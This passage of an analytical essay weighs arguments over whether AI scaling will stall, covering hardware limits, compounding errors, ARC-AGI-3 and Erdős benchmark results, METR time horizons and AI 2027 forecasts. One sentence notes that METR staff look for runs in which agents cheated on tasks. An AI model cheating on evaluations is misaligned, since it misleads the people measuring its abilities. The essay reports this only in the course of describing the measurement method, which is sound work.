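But loss is a poor measure of useful ability. If a model's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8, the probability it assigns to a typical 100-word passage rises by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. Small gains also add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.5 percent, the chance is 61 percent. However, a model can also lower its loss by getting better at predicting text nobody needs it to predict, such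 as legal boilerplate. Companies also train models further on tasks with checkable answers, which can make them much more useful without improving their prediction of ordinary text.

The power law also doesn't show where human ability lies. Dettmers doesn't estimate what the last affordable model could do, and without that estimate, a limit on scaling doesn't show that AI will stop short of superintelligence. His direct objection to superintelligence is that self-improvement will meet the same rising costs, so it will fill gaps in what AI can do without extending the frontier. This is an argument against a runaway intelligence explosion, but if AI already beats people in some fields and then fills its gaps in the others, the result is close to ASI as Bostrom defined it.

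His case against AGI rests partly on a demanding definition that includes physical work. He thinks data for training robots is too expensive to collect and that most of the remaining jobs for robots, such as stitching sleeves to T-shirts, aren't worth automating. He may be right about robots, but an AI wouldn't need to do physical work to count as superintelligent.

### Dan Fu's reply

A week later Dan Fu answered with an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and works for Together AI, which sells computing for AI. His team there writes kernels, the small programs that tell a GPU how to carry out each operation. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that leading training runs use only about 20 percent of the operations their chips could perform, and that inference (running a finished model) often uses a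 single-digit percentage.

Meta's own numbers support the 20 percent figure. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, quotes Meta as saying it trained its Llama 4 Behemoth model in 8-bit precision on 32,000 GPUs, at 390 trillion operations per second each. If these were Nvidia H100s, which can do about 1,980 trillion at that precision, Meta used 20 percent of their capacity. The same speed is 39 percent of the H100's 16-bit maximum, so part of the apparent waste comes from measuring against the higher 8-bit maximum. The Information reported that Elon Musk's xAI was using even less of its capacity, about 11 percent across some 500,000 GPUs.

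The Information adds that low utilisation is less of a problem in inference, because developers can run finished models in more predictable ways. This and Fu's account can both be true, because a GPU can be in constant use and still do little arithmetic if it spends most of its time fetching data. In that case, the low figure results from the problem Dettmers describes. Better kernels can recover some of the lost capacity, for example by fetching data less often, but they can't remove the need to move it.

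Even perfect use of the hardware would only raise utilization from 20 percent to 100 percent, a fivefold gain in effective compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about four to five times a year, so this gain equals roughly one year of growth. Using the 2020 scaling-law exponent that relates loss to compute, it would lower the loss by about 8 percent.

Fu also argues that released models lag behind the newest hardware, because companies trained them on older chips and had not yet made full use of clusters of 100,000 or more new ones. Going from Meta's 32,000 GPUs to 100,000 gives another factor of three, and the 4-bit training he also suggests might double the speed. With perfect utilisation, the total gain is a factor of 30, or about 60 if each new GPU is also twice as fast. At recent growth rates, that gain would be used up in two to three years. Dettmers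 had estimated one or two years, so the two differ by about a year on how long progress can continue on hardware that companies already had or were about to install.

Fu's case for further progress depends on companies continuing to build larger clusters, or on engineers finding much better designs or training methods. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is optimistic about design. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that engineers who design the model, the kernels and the chip together can combine several twofold gains into a hundredfold one, which would take about seven doublings. But the model then depends on the chip. DeepSeek shaped parts of its model for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the model runs poorly on Google's chips.

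In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Trask argues that companies haven't already recovered their wasted computing capacity because customers switch easily to whichever model is best, so a laboratory can rationally waste $90 million to build that model sooner. He also thinks laboratories reduce their waste tenfold each year. He must be counting inefficient methods as well as idle chips, since a company at 20 percent utilisation can gain only a factor of five by using its chips fully.

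Dettmers is pessimistic about this kind of work. He stopped specialising in efficiency research in 2024, partly because he saw diminishing returns. But his results since then show how much a model can improve without better chips. He took a small open model that solved about 0 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model kept getting the names of functions slightly wrong, so he added a search that matched each wrong name to the nearest real one, and the score rose to 7 percent. He then made sure that the model's commands always ended properly, which raised the score to 14 percent, and further fixes raised it to 24 percent. GPT-4o, a far better-resourced model from OpenAI, scored about 25 percent at the time.

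Later he and four colleagues, starting with 32 GPUs, trained a smaller model on a larger model's work, and it matched the larger model on a particular company's or project's code. The result shows that a limit on chips is not the same as a limit on what AI can do, though scale may still be necessary, since the result partly depended on the compute used to train the larger model. Dettmers similarly warned in December that better software could make the big laboratories' hardware a liability.

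In January 2026 the investor Matt Turck interviewed Dettmers and Fu for The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* They kept to their positions on hardware, with Dettmers stressing the movement of data and Fu the unused capacity. They agreed that AI's impact depends on how useful and widely adopted it is, and that agents were already worth using. Fu said agents could now help even with GPU kernels, which he considers the hardest programming of all, if the person in charge gives them clear context and divides up the work. Dettmers, who calls superintelligence a fantasy, said that agents should write 90 percent of code and text.

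### How far away the physical limits are

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, estimates the remaining room for AI progress in terms of effective compute. This measure counts a software improvement that halves the computing needed as a doubling of the hardware.

For chips, Forethought uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If one operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, a perfect conventional chip could do 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 3 million times today's 10^13. Forethought also cites Epoch AI's estimate that current chip technology has room for a 200-fold gain. Dettmers would have good reason to prefer the lower figure, because Landauer's limit leaves out the energy needed to move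 bits across a chip.

Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. That share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could raise total energy supply about 3,000-fold, so together they would allow chip production to grow about 300,000-fold.

The software estimate is the most speculative. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, and Forethought guessed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet built, would take 10^29. If an operation is equally useful in both, training could become 100,000 times more efficient before it matched a human. Forethought multiplies this by a further 10^4 to 10^10 because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. The middle of the resulting range is 10^12.

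The table shows how long each of these would last if effective compute grew 4.5-fold a year, and how far each would lower the loss, assuming the 2020 exponent and no floor.

| Source of improvement | Factor | Years of growth | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect utilisation, starting from 20% | 5 | 1 | 8% |
| Better chips with current technology | 200 | 3.5 | 23% |
| Chip production on Earth | 300,000 | 8 | 47% |
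| Chips at Landauer's limit | 3 million | 10 | 53% |
| Better software | 10^12 | 18 | 75% |

These figures support both sides. Present hardware is very far from physical limits, so Dettmers is wrong if he means that physics leaves little room for improvement. But exponential growth would use up a factor of 200 in less than four years, and no company can keep multiplying its spending by four. He is probably right that scaling must slow, though slower scaling could still bring large gains over a few decades.

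### The prediction at the end of 2026

By late 2026, companies were still catching up with hardware from 2024. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* notes that Nvidia released its GB200 rack, which connects 72 GPUs, in 2024, but that gigawatt-scale systems built from it came only in 2026. Nesov expects the same delay with Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, a 2027 machine whose chips can share 150 terabytes of fast memory, and thinks companies won't have enough of them until late 2028 or 2029. So even if engineers run out of ideas for racks in 2027, as Dettmers predicted, models could keep benefiting from existing designs after that.

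Construction isn't slowing down either. SemiAnalysis (2026) forecast in October that data centres would add 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. It put capacity already under construction at 60 gigawatts and lease contracts at $1.3 trillion. Fifty gigawatts is about 1.4 percent of the world's average electricity use, which is roughly 3,500 gigawatts. That is at least four times the share that Forethought attributed to all AI chips in early 2025, although some of the new capacity won't be used for AI and much of it will serve customers instead of training models.

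SemiAnalysis is less sure about 2028, and in November it called a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk to American construction. Nesov also expects that once a single training system costs around $100 billion, companies won't be able to scale much faster than chips improve, unless reliable agents arrive first. Permits and budgets could slow scaling long before physical limits do. Dettmers correctly predicted the rising costs, but he also said that more scaling would become physically infeasible.

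Dettmers' claims about trade-offs have held up better. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) reported that OpenAI and other laboratories were evaluating specialized inference chips from Cerebras and Nvidia. These chips answer each user faster, but GPUs remain very good at serving many users at once. Dettmers also warned that customers might switch to other companies' hardware. By October, SemiAnalysis was describing Amazon's Trainium chips as good for training and reporting that DeepSeek supported Huawei's chips.

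The one-year version of his prediction looks wrong, since companies were still scaling up in late 2026 and AI systems kept improving on most tests. The two-year version remains open until December 2027. If the new data centres open on schedule, it can be right only in the weaker sense that the extra hardware improves models little more than better software would have. Outsiders will struggle to check this because laboratories usually change hardware, data and training methods together.

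## Whether today's models fail in ways that more training will not fix

More computing power only helps if training can fix the models' faults, and some practitioners think certain faults will remain. Jeremy Howard says LLMs fail badly outside their training data. Yann LeCun says their errors accumulate over long outputs. Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work on self-driving cars at Tesla, says each step towards reliability takes as much work as the one before.

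### Howard on training data

In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Howard compares an LLM to a curve fitted to a set of points. The curve is reliable between the points, but beyond them it can go in any direction. For example, the parabola y = 4x(π − x)/π² stays within 0.06 of the sine wave between 0 and π, but at 2π, where the sine wave is 0, the parabola is at −8. Howard thinks LLMs do the same in many more dimensions. His research involves problems nobody has solved before, and several times a day he sees a model go from very clever to "worse than stupid", after which he finds no point in continuing the conversation.

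Howard accepts that models can do things that seem creative by combining what people have written, and that nobody knows the limits of this. His example is a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, which Anthropic had Claude write in the language Rust. Anthropic presented it as independent work, since Claude had no access to any compiler's source code. But Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, told Howard that the program repeated one of Lattner's own design choices, which nobody else had made and which he now considers a mistake. Howard concludes that Claude mostly translated existing work into Rust.

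That is good evidence of copying in one case. The curve is weaker as a general argument, because how well a fit extends depends on what you fit. If you fit a sine wave to the same points instead of a parabola, it will be right at 2π and everywhere else. If Howard's early hunch about text prediction is right, a network can learn the abstractions behind the text and apply them to cases it has never seen, so only tests can show how far a model's abilities extend. Doubting that LLMs are useful is also different from doubting that they can handle anything new. In the LessWrong discussion *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, one experienced programmer had stopped using coding assistants, tired of maintaining the code they produced, but still wasn't sure that LLMs are good only inside their training distribution.

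### Errors that compound

LeCun's argument, which he made in talks in 2023, concerns how an LLM writes. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and predicts the next from everything written so far. Suppose each step has a probability e of an error from which the answer can't recover, and that the errors are independent. The probability that n steps all go right is then

P = (1 − e)^n.

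If a model had a 1 percent chance of error at each step, it would complete 100 steps without error 37 percent of the time, as mentioned earlier, and would almost never complete 1,000. LeCun concluded that LLMs needed a major redesign.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on the words "can't recover". Suppose that the model, or a program that checks its work, finds and repairs a share c of the errors. Then

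P = (1 − e(1 − c))^n.

The effect of compounding errors depends on how many of them a system catches and repairs. A system that makes an error on 1 percent of steps and repairs none will complete a 69-step task about half the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it will complete a 100-step task 90 percent of the time, and the task length it can complete half the time rises to 693 steps. If it repairs 99 in 100, that length rises to about 6,900 steps.

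How reliably mistakes can be caught varies widely between fields. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to write out in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. To have even odds of getting every line right without checking, a writer could make only about one error per 1.7 million lines. Neither people nor models are that reliable, but Lean rejects a faulty step and the writer can try again. No such program can check a business plan, and a model that has misunderstood what the client wants may approve its own mistakes, because the same misunderstanding guides its review.

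Karpathy calls each tenfold cut in failures a "nine", after the figures 90, 99 and 99.9 percent. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that every nine takes the same amount of work, and that his team at Tesla gained two or three in about five years. He estimated that AGI was about a decade away. Progress is difficult partly because rarer failures take more trials to find. Finding 100 failures takes 10,000 trials on average when a system is 99 percent reliable, and a million when it is 99.99 percent reliable.

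Karpathy's claim is less pessimistic than it sounds, though, when put into LeCun's formula. Each extra nine of reliability makes tasks about ten times as long feasible at the same success rate. If every nine takes the same amount of work, steady work produces exponential growth in task length, which is roughly what forecasters see in METR's time horizons. How much this helps depends on the job. A self-driving car that makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 trips is unfit for sale, but a coding agent that fails once in ten attempts can be useful if someone checks the result.

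In January 2026, soon after that interview, Karpathy wrote that within weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to having agents write about 80 percent of it. He also warned that the agents made subtle conceptual errors and needed close watching. This is consistent with his claim about nines, since he was supplying the later nines of reliability himself by checking the agents' work.

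### Comparing the formula with a measurement

If the error rate is constant per minute of skilled-human work, a model with a 50% time horizon of T succeeds on a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/T), and its 80% horizon should be T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32 T. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

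Opus 4.5 was thus less reliable on short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest. Its success rate at 27 minutes was 80 percent, while the formula predicts 94 percent. But its success rate also seems to fall more slowly as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, and the curve through these two horizons gives about 31 percent success at 19 hours, while a constant error rate would give 6 percent.

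Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length could also explain this result, even if the model doesn't repair its mistakes on long tasks. If 16 percent of tasks at every length were beyond Opus 4.5, and it made unrecoverable errors at a constant rate on the rest, the 80% horizon would again be 27 minutes, even though errors would compound just as LeCun said. Success at 19 hours would then be 11 percent. Separating these explanations would take many more long tasks than METR had. Its 95 percent confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. At the bottom of that range, a constant error rate predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the measured 27. The comparison is evidence against a single error rate for all tasks, but it doesn't show how well the model corrects itself.

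### ARC-AGI-3

If Howard is right about novelty, models should do badly on problems unlike those they trained on. To test this, Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation built the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of 135 simple video games. Each game appears as a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

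The foundation also describes a check for novelty in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), under which two games are too alike if one program could solve both and be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, 55 are semi-private for official tests and 55 are private for a competition.

A model's score on each level is the number of moves a human needed divided by the number the model needed, with the result squared. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Thinking between moves does not affect the score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at launch the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described the figure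 as the median among players who finished the level, which is easier to match.

| Time in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC Prize's standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it shows the model each screen, passes on the model's moves and controls what the model can still see on the next turn. ARC Prize uses the same harness for every company. The model can keep notes, but according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised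 the old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent.

ARC Prize replied that leaving out each provider's own settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It now publishes scores with and without those settings. With OpenAI's context management, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent on the semi-private games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the same context management even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". It adds that many outlets, including TNW, had misleadingly compared the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard harness.

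Still, giving a model better memory is different from telling it how to play. In a test with Duke University shortly before launch, Opus 4.6 with a harness that people had written for one game scored 97.1 percent on that game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's context management worked across 55 games that the company had not seen. The 62.7 percent score is the right one for comparing models, while 99.9 percent is closer to what a customer can get. With the provider's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves. People remain cheaper, at about $13 per game plus $5 for finishing it, compared with about $340 per game for the 99.9 percent run.

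The foundation had already described how training could defeat such tests. A laboratory can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that a program has verified. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle may closely resemble one the model has practised on. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched their number codes to colours although the prompt had not mentioned the colours.

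Doubters have some evidence that the same happened here. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This is the pattern Howard describes, although the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on.

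Forecasters can reply that if practice on similar games explains the improvement, then more training fixed the failure, and in less than six months. Doubters can still argue that each new field will need its own practice, and that practice works only where the model has enough background knowledge and a program can check its answers. *ARC-AGI-3* states the same two conditions for today's reasoning models. Whether laboratories can meet them in nearly every intellectual field matters more for ASI than any score on these games. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and the real world often has neither.

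The cause of the early failures is also in some doubt. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance depends more on perception than on planning. If so, models failed partly because they had trouble interpreting 4,096 numbers as a picture. The Decoder had drawn the opposite conclusion from the Duke test, because Opus 4.6 could play well once people gave it a strategy.

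### Open problems in mathematics

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems that vary greatly in difficulty. In March, Howard said AI solutions to some of them combined closely related things people had already worked out, and were not "sparks of insight". The evidence at the time gave him some support. In January, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that AI attempts succeeded only one to two percent of the time, mostly on easier problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might remain unable to solve even moderately difficult ones.

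Epoch AI then built a harder test with Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. It gets one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours, with no internet access but an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The model can't have memorised an answer, because nobody had solved the problems. The list is fixed, so Epoch AI reports the failures as well as the successes.

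GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's successes were probably not luck, because it solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four. With bigger budgets it solved three more, though the whole effort cost over $220,000.

One of those three dates from 1931 and concerns how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 meets this condition, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, which has a slightly smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best known construction had reached about 0.22 × 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some sets have a maximum below that fraction of 2^n.

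These comparisons also answer a complaint about earlier announcements. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that OpenAI had not shown that older models couldn't do the same, and a mathematician had reproduced the result with the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. On Bloom's list, the older models given the same budget as Astra solved nothing.

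It is harder to tell whether Astra's proofs contain new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, and that experts need time to tell whether this has happened. Bloom agrees with Howard that many earlier AI solutions were straightforward modifications of familiar techniques, but he calls the exceptions, including the unit distance result, "a watershed moment". Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days. A great deal of good human mathematics recombines existing ideas in the same way, so even if Howard called this recombination too, that wouldn't show that AI must remain worse than the best mathematicians.

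Doubters can point to 56 of the unsolved conjectures on which Astra made further attempts, bringing the total for those to 172 without success. Forecasters look at the speed of change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The test is also harder than ordinary mathematics because everything must be written in Lean. In October, First Proof (2026) had experts grade ordinary written solutions to ten research problems that were known to have short answers. Astra got seven right for $36, and a harness built on it got nine right for $1,888. Models evidently do much better on problems with short solutions than on those that have resisted experts for decades. Howard would expect that, but models can solve much harder problems now than they could in March.

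Neither benchmark tests his complaint about software design. When he asks an LLM for a design that people haven't produced many times before, he gets one that looks like the existing designs he is trying to get away from. He was describing the models of March 2026. To test the claim on newer models, experienced engineers would have to judge designs for unfamiliar problems without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them, because no program can check a design as Lean checks a proof.

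## What forecasters infer from trends in AI capability

Newport and other doubters ask for a positive reason to expect ASI, and forecasters think measured trends in AI capability provide one. The length of task that AI models can complete has doubled every few months for several years. If that continues, AI systems will soon do work that takes a skilled person a month. Forecasters expect such systems to take over much of AI research, and the resulting faster progress to produce ASI.

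### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It first pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. When it has no reliable times, it mainly uses experts' estimates.

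METR then has an AI agent try each task six times. Software scores the results, and staff look for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b),

where p(t) is the probability of success on a task of length t, T is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent doesn't have even odds on every task of length T. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

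In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. The first five rows below come from that release. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
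| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable |

The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the starting year and the tasks used. METR's January release gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On the old task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55 percent when METR changed the tasks.

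Still, the trend is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for and that could change the doubling time.

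### From the trend to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to a working month therefore takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4), and going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a month of work | From 16 hours to a year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 131 days | 15 months | 30 months |
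| 196 days | 22 months | 45 months |

Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, AI would reach month-long tasks between early 2027 and early 2028. This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The true horizon in March was 16 hours.
- The doubling time will stay constant, although computing and spending may not keep growing at the same pace.
- Each doubling of length adds about the same amount of difficulty.
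- Success half the time is good enough.
- Month-long tasks resemble METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear goals that software can check.
- Progress in software says something about progress elsewhere.

The forecasts' starting point is uncertain. METR's January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon spans 3.6 doublings, more than the increase from 16 hours to a month. Forecasters can answer that an error in the starting point only shifts the date. If the horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by the time 1.2 doublings take, which is between three and a half and eight months.

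The assumption that equal multiples of task length are equal steps in difficulty is wrong for at least some task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises fairly steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

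In METR's figures, horizons doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every three months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Fithian's result doesn't explain this speed-up, because if AI had improved at a constant rate, horizons should have risen quickly to 30 minutes and then more slowly. But the result does make it risky to assume that the next tenfold gain will be as easy as the last one, since METR had so few long tasks.

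Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If 50% success isn't reliable enough and people need 80%, the forecast for month-long work is therefore two doublings later, or 6 to 13 months. METR has found similar trends at both levels and expects the same at higher ones, but it doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones. Nobody has the data to estimate the delay if people need 99.9% success.

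### Other measures of progress

METR's tasks are a small sample from a few fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. On this scale, GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the best score has recently risen by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI, and by 16.4 according to OpenAI's internal version of the index.

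Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which almost exactly matches METR's doubling time since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

The index also has no natural unit. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but a point on the index might represent a small gain in usefulness at one level and a large one at another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* applies this objection to every measure of AI ability. The objection is a good reply to the claim that intelligence is growing exponentially. It is weaker against a forecast that AI will complete a certain kind of task by a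 certain date, because that forecast doesn't need a unit of intelligence.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the 50 problems. Epoch AI later corrected the set and cut it to 43, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Few people expected such a jump in 14 months. But a score this close to the maximum can't show how far the model's ability extends beyond the benchmark, and the same model solved only two of Bloom's 68 open conjectures within the test's standard budget.

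*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a separate set of machine-learning tasks and finds a similar rate of growth, with horizons doubling every 4.8 months. Its estimates rise from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, though the Opus 4.6 estimate is three times METR's.

The recent acceleration may cover fewer kinds of work than the long-run growth. Epoch AI found it in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and laboratories have focused much of their training. Epoch AI found no acceleration in WeirdML's scores, though it had little data from before reasoning models. The evidence for a doubling time of 89 days therefore comes mostly from work with checkable answers.

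### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that he extends METR's trend line until AI can do coding tasks that take a month. He thinks AI could automate AI research at about that point, and he stops extending the line there because he expects AI to speed up its own development.

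*AI 2027* also used a curve that rises faster than an exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. There is a decent argument for this. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long it takes the person, would have an infinite time horizon. AI can only reach that point if the doublings speed up at some stage.

Small changes in how quickly the doublings speed up have a large effect on the forecast date. Suppose the next doubling takes 89 days and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last (these rates are invented). Infinitely many doublings then fit into 89/0.1 = 890 days, or about two and a half years. If each takes 5 percent less, the total is nearly five years. When METR compared curves in 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, which speeds up in this way. A forecaster who uses such a curve is therefore relying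 mostly on the argument about infinity.

In August 2025, readers of the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* compared the forecast in *AI 2027* with GPT-5's results. The scenario's faster-than-exponential curve reached an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 managed 25 minutes. One reader called this strong evidence against the curve. In November, Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes. Mythos Preview reached four hours the following spring, about twelve months after the scenario's publication in April 2025, compared with the forecast of about nine, although METR had changed its tasks in between.

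The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario places in late 2027, 30 months after publication, would come after 45 months, in early 2029.

Kokotajlo has moved his forecast back and forth. Rodriguez reports that his median was 2027 when he published the scenario and 2029 by September 2025. (She says in one place that the later date is for superintelligence and in another that it is for AGI.) He said he changed it because his team had built a better forecasting model and because a METR experiment had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, even though the programmers believed the tools sped them up. He also put the chance of a long plateau at 10 to 20 percent.

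In November 2026 he went back to the earlier date. "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", he wrote, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had already found that progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

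### Whether the tests resemble real work

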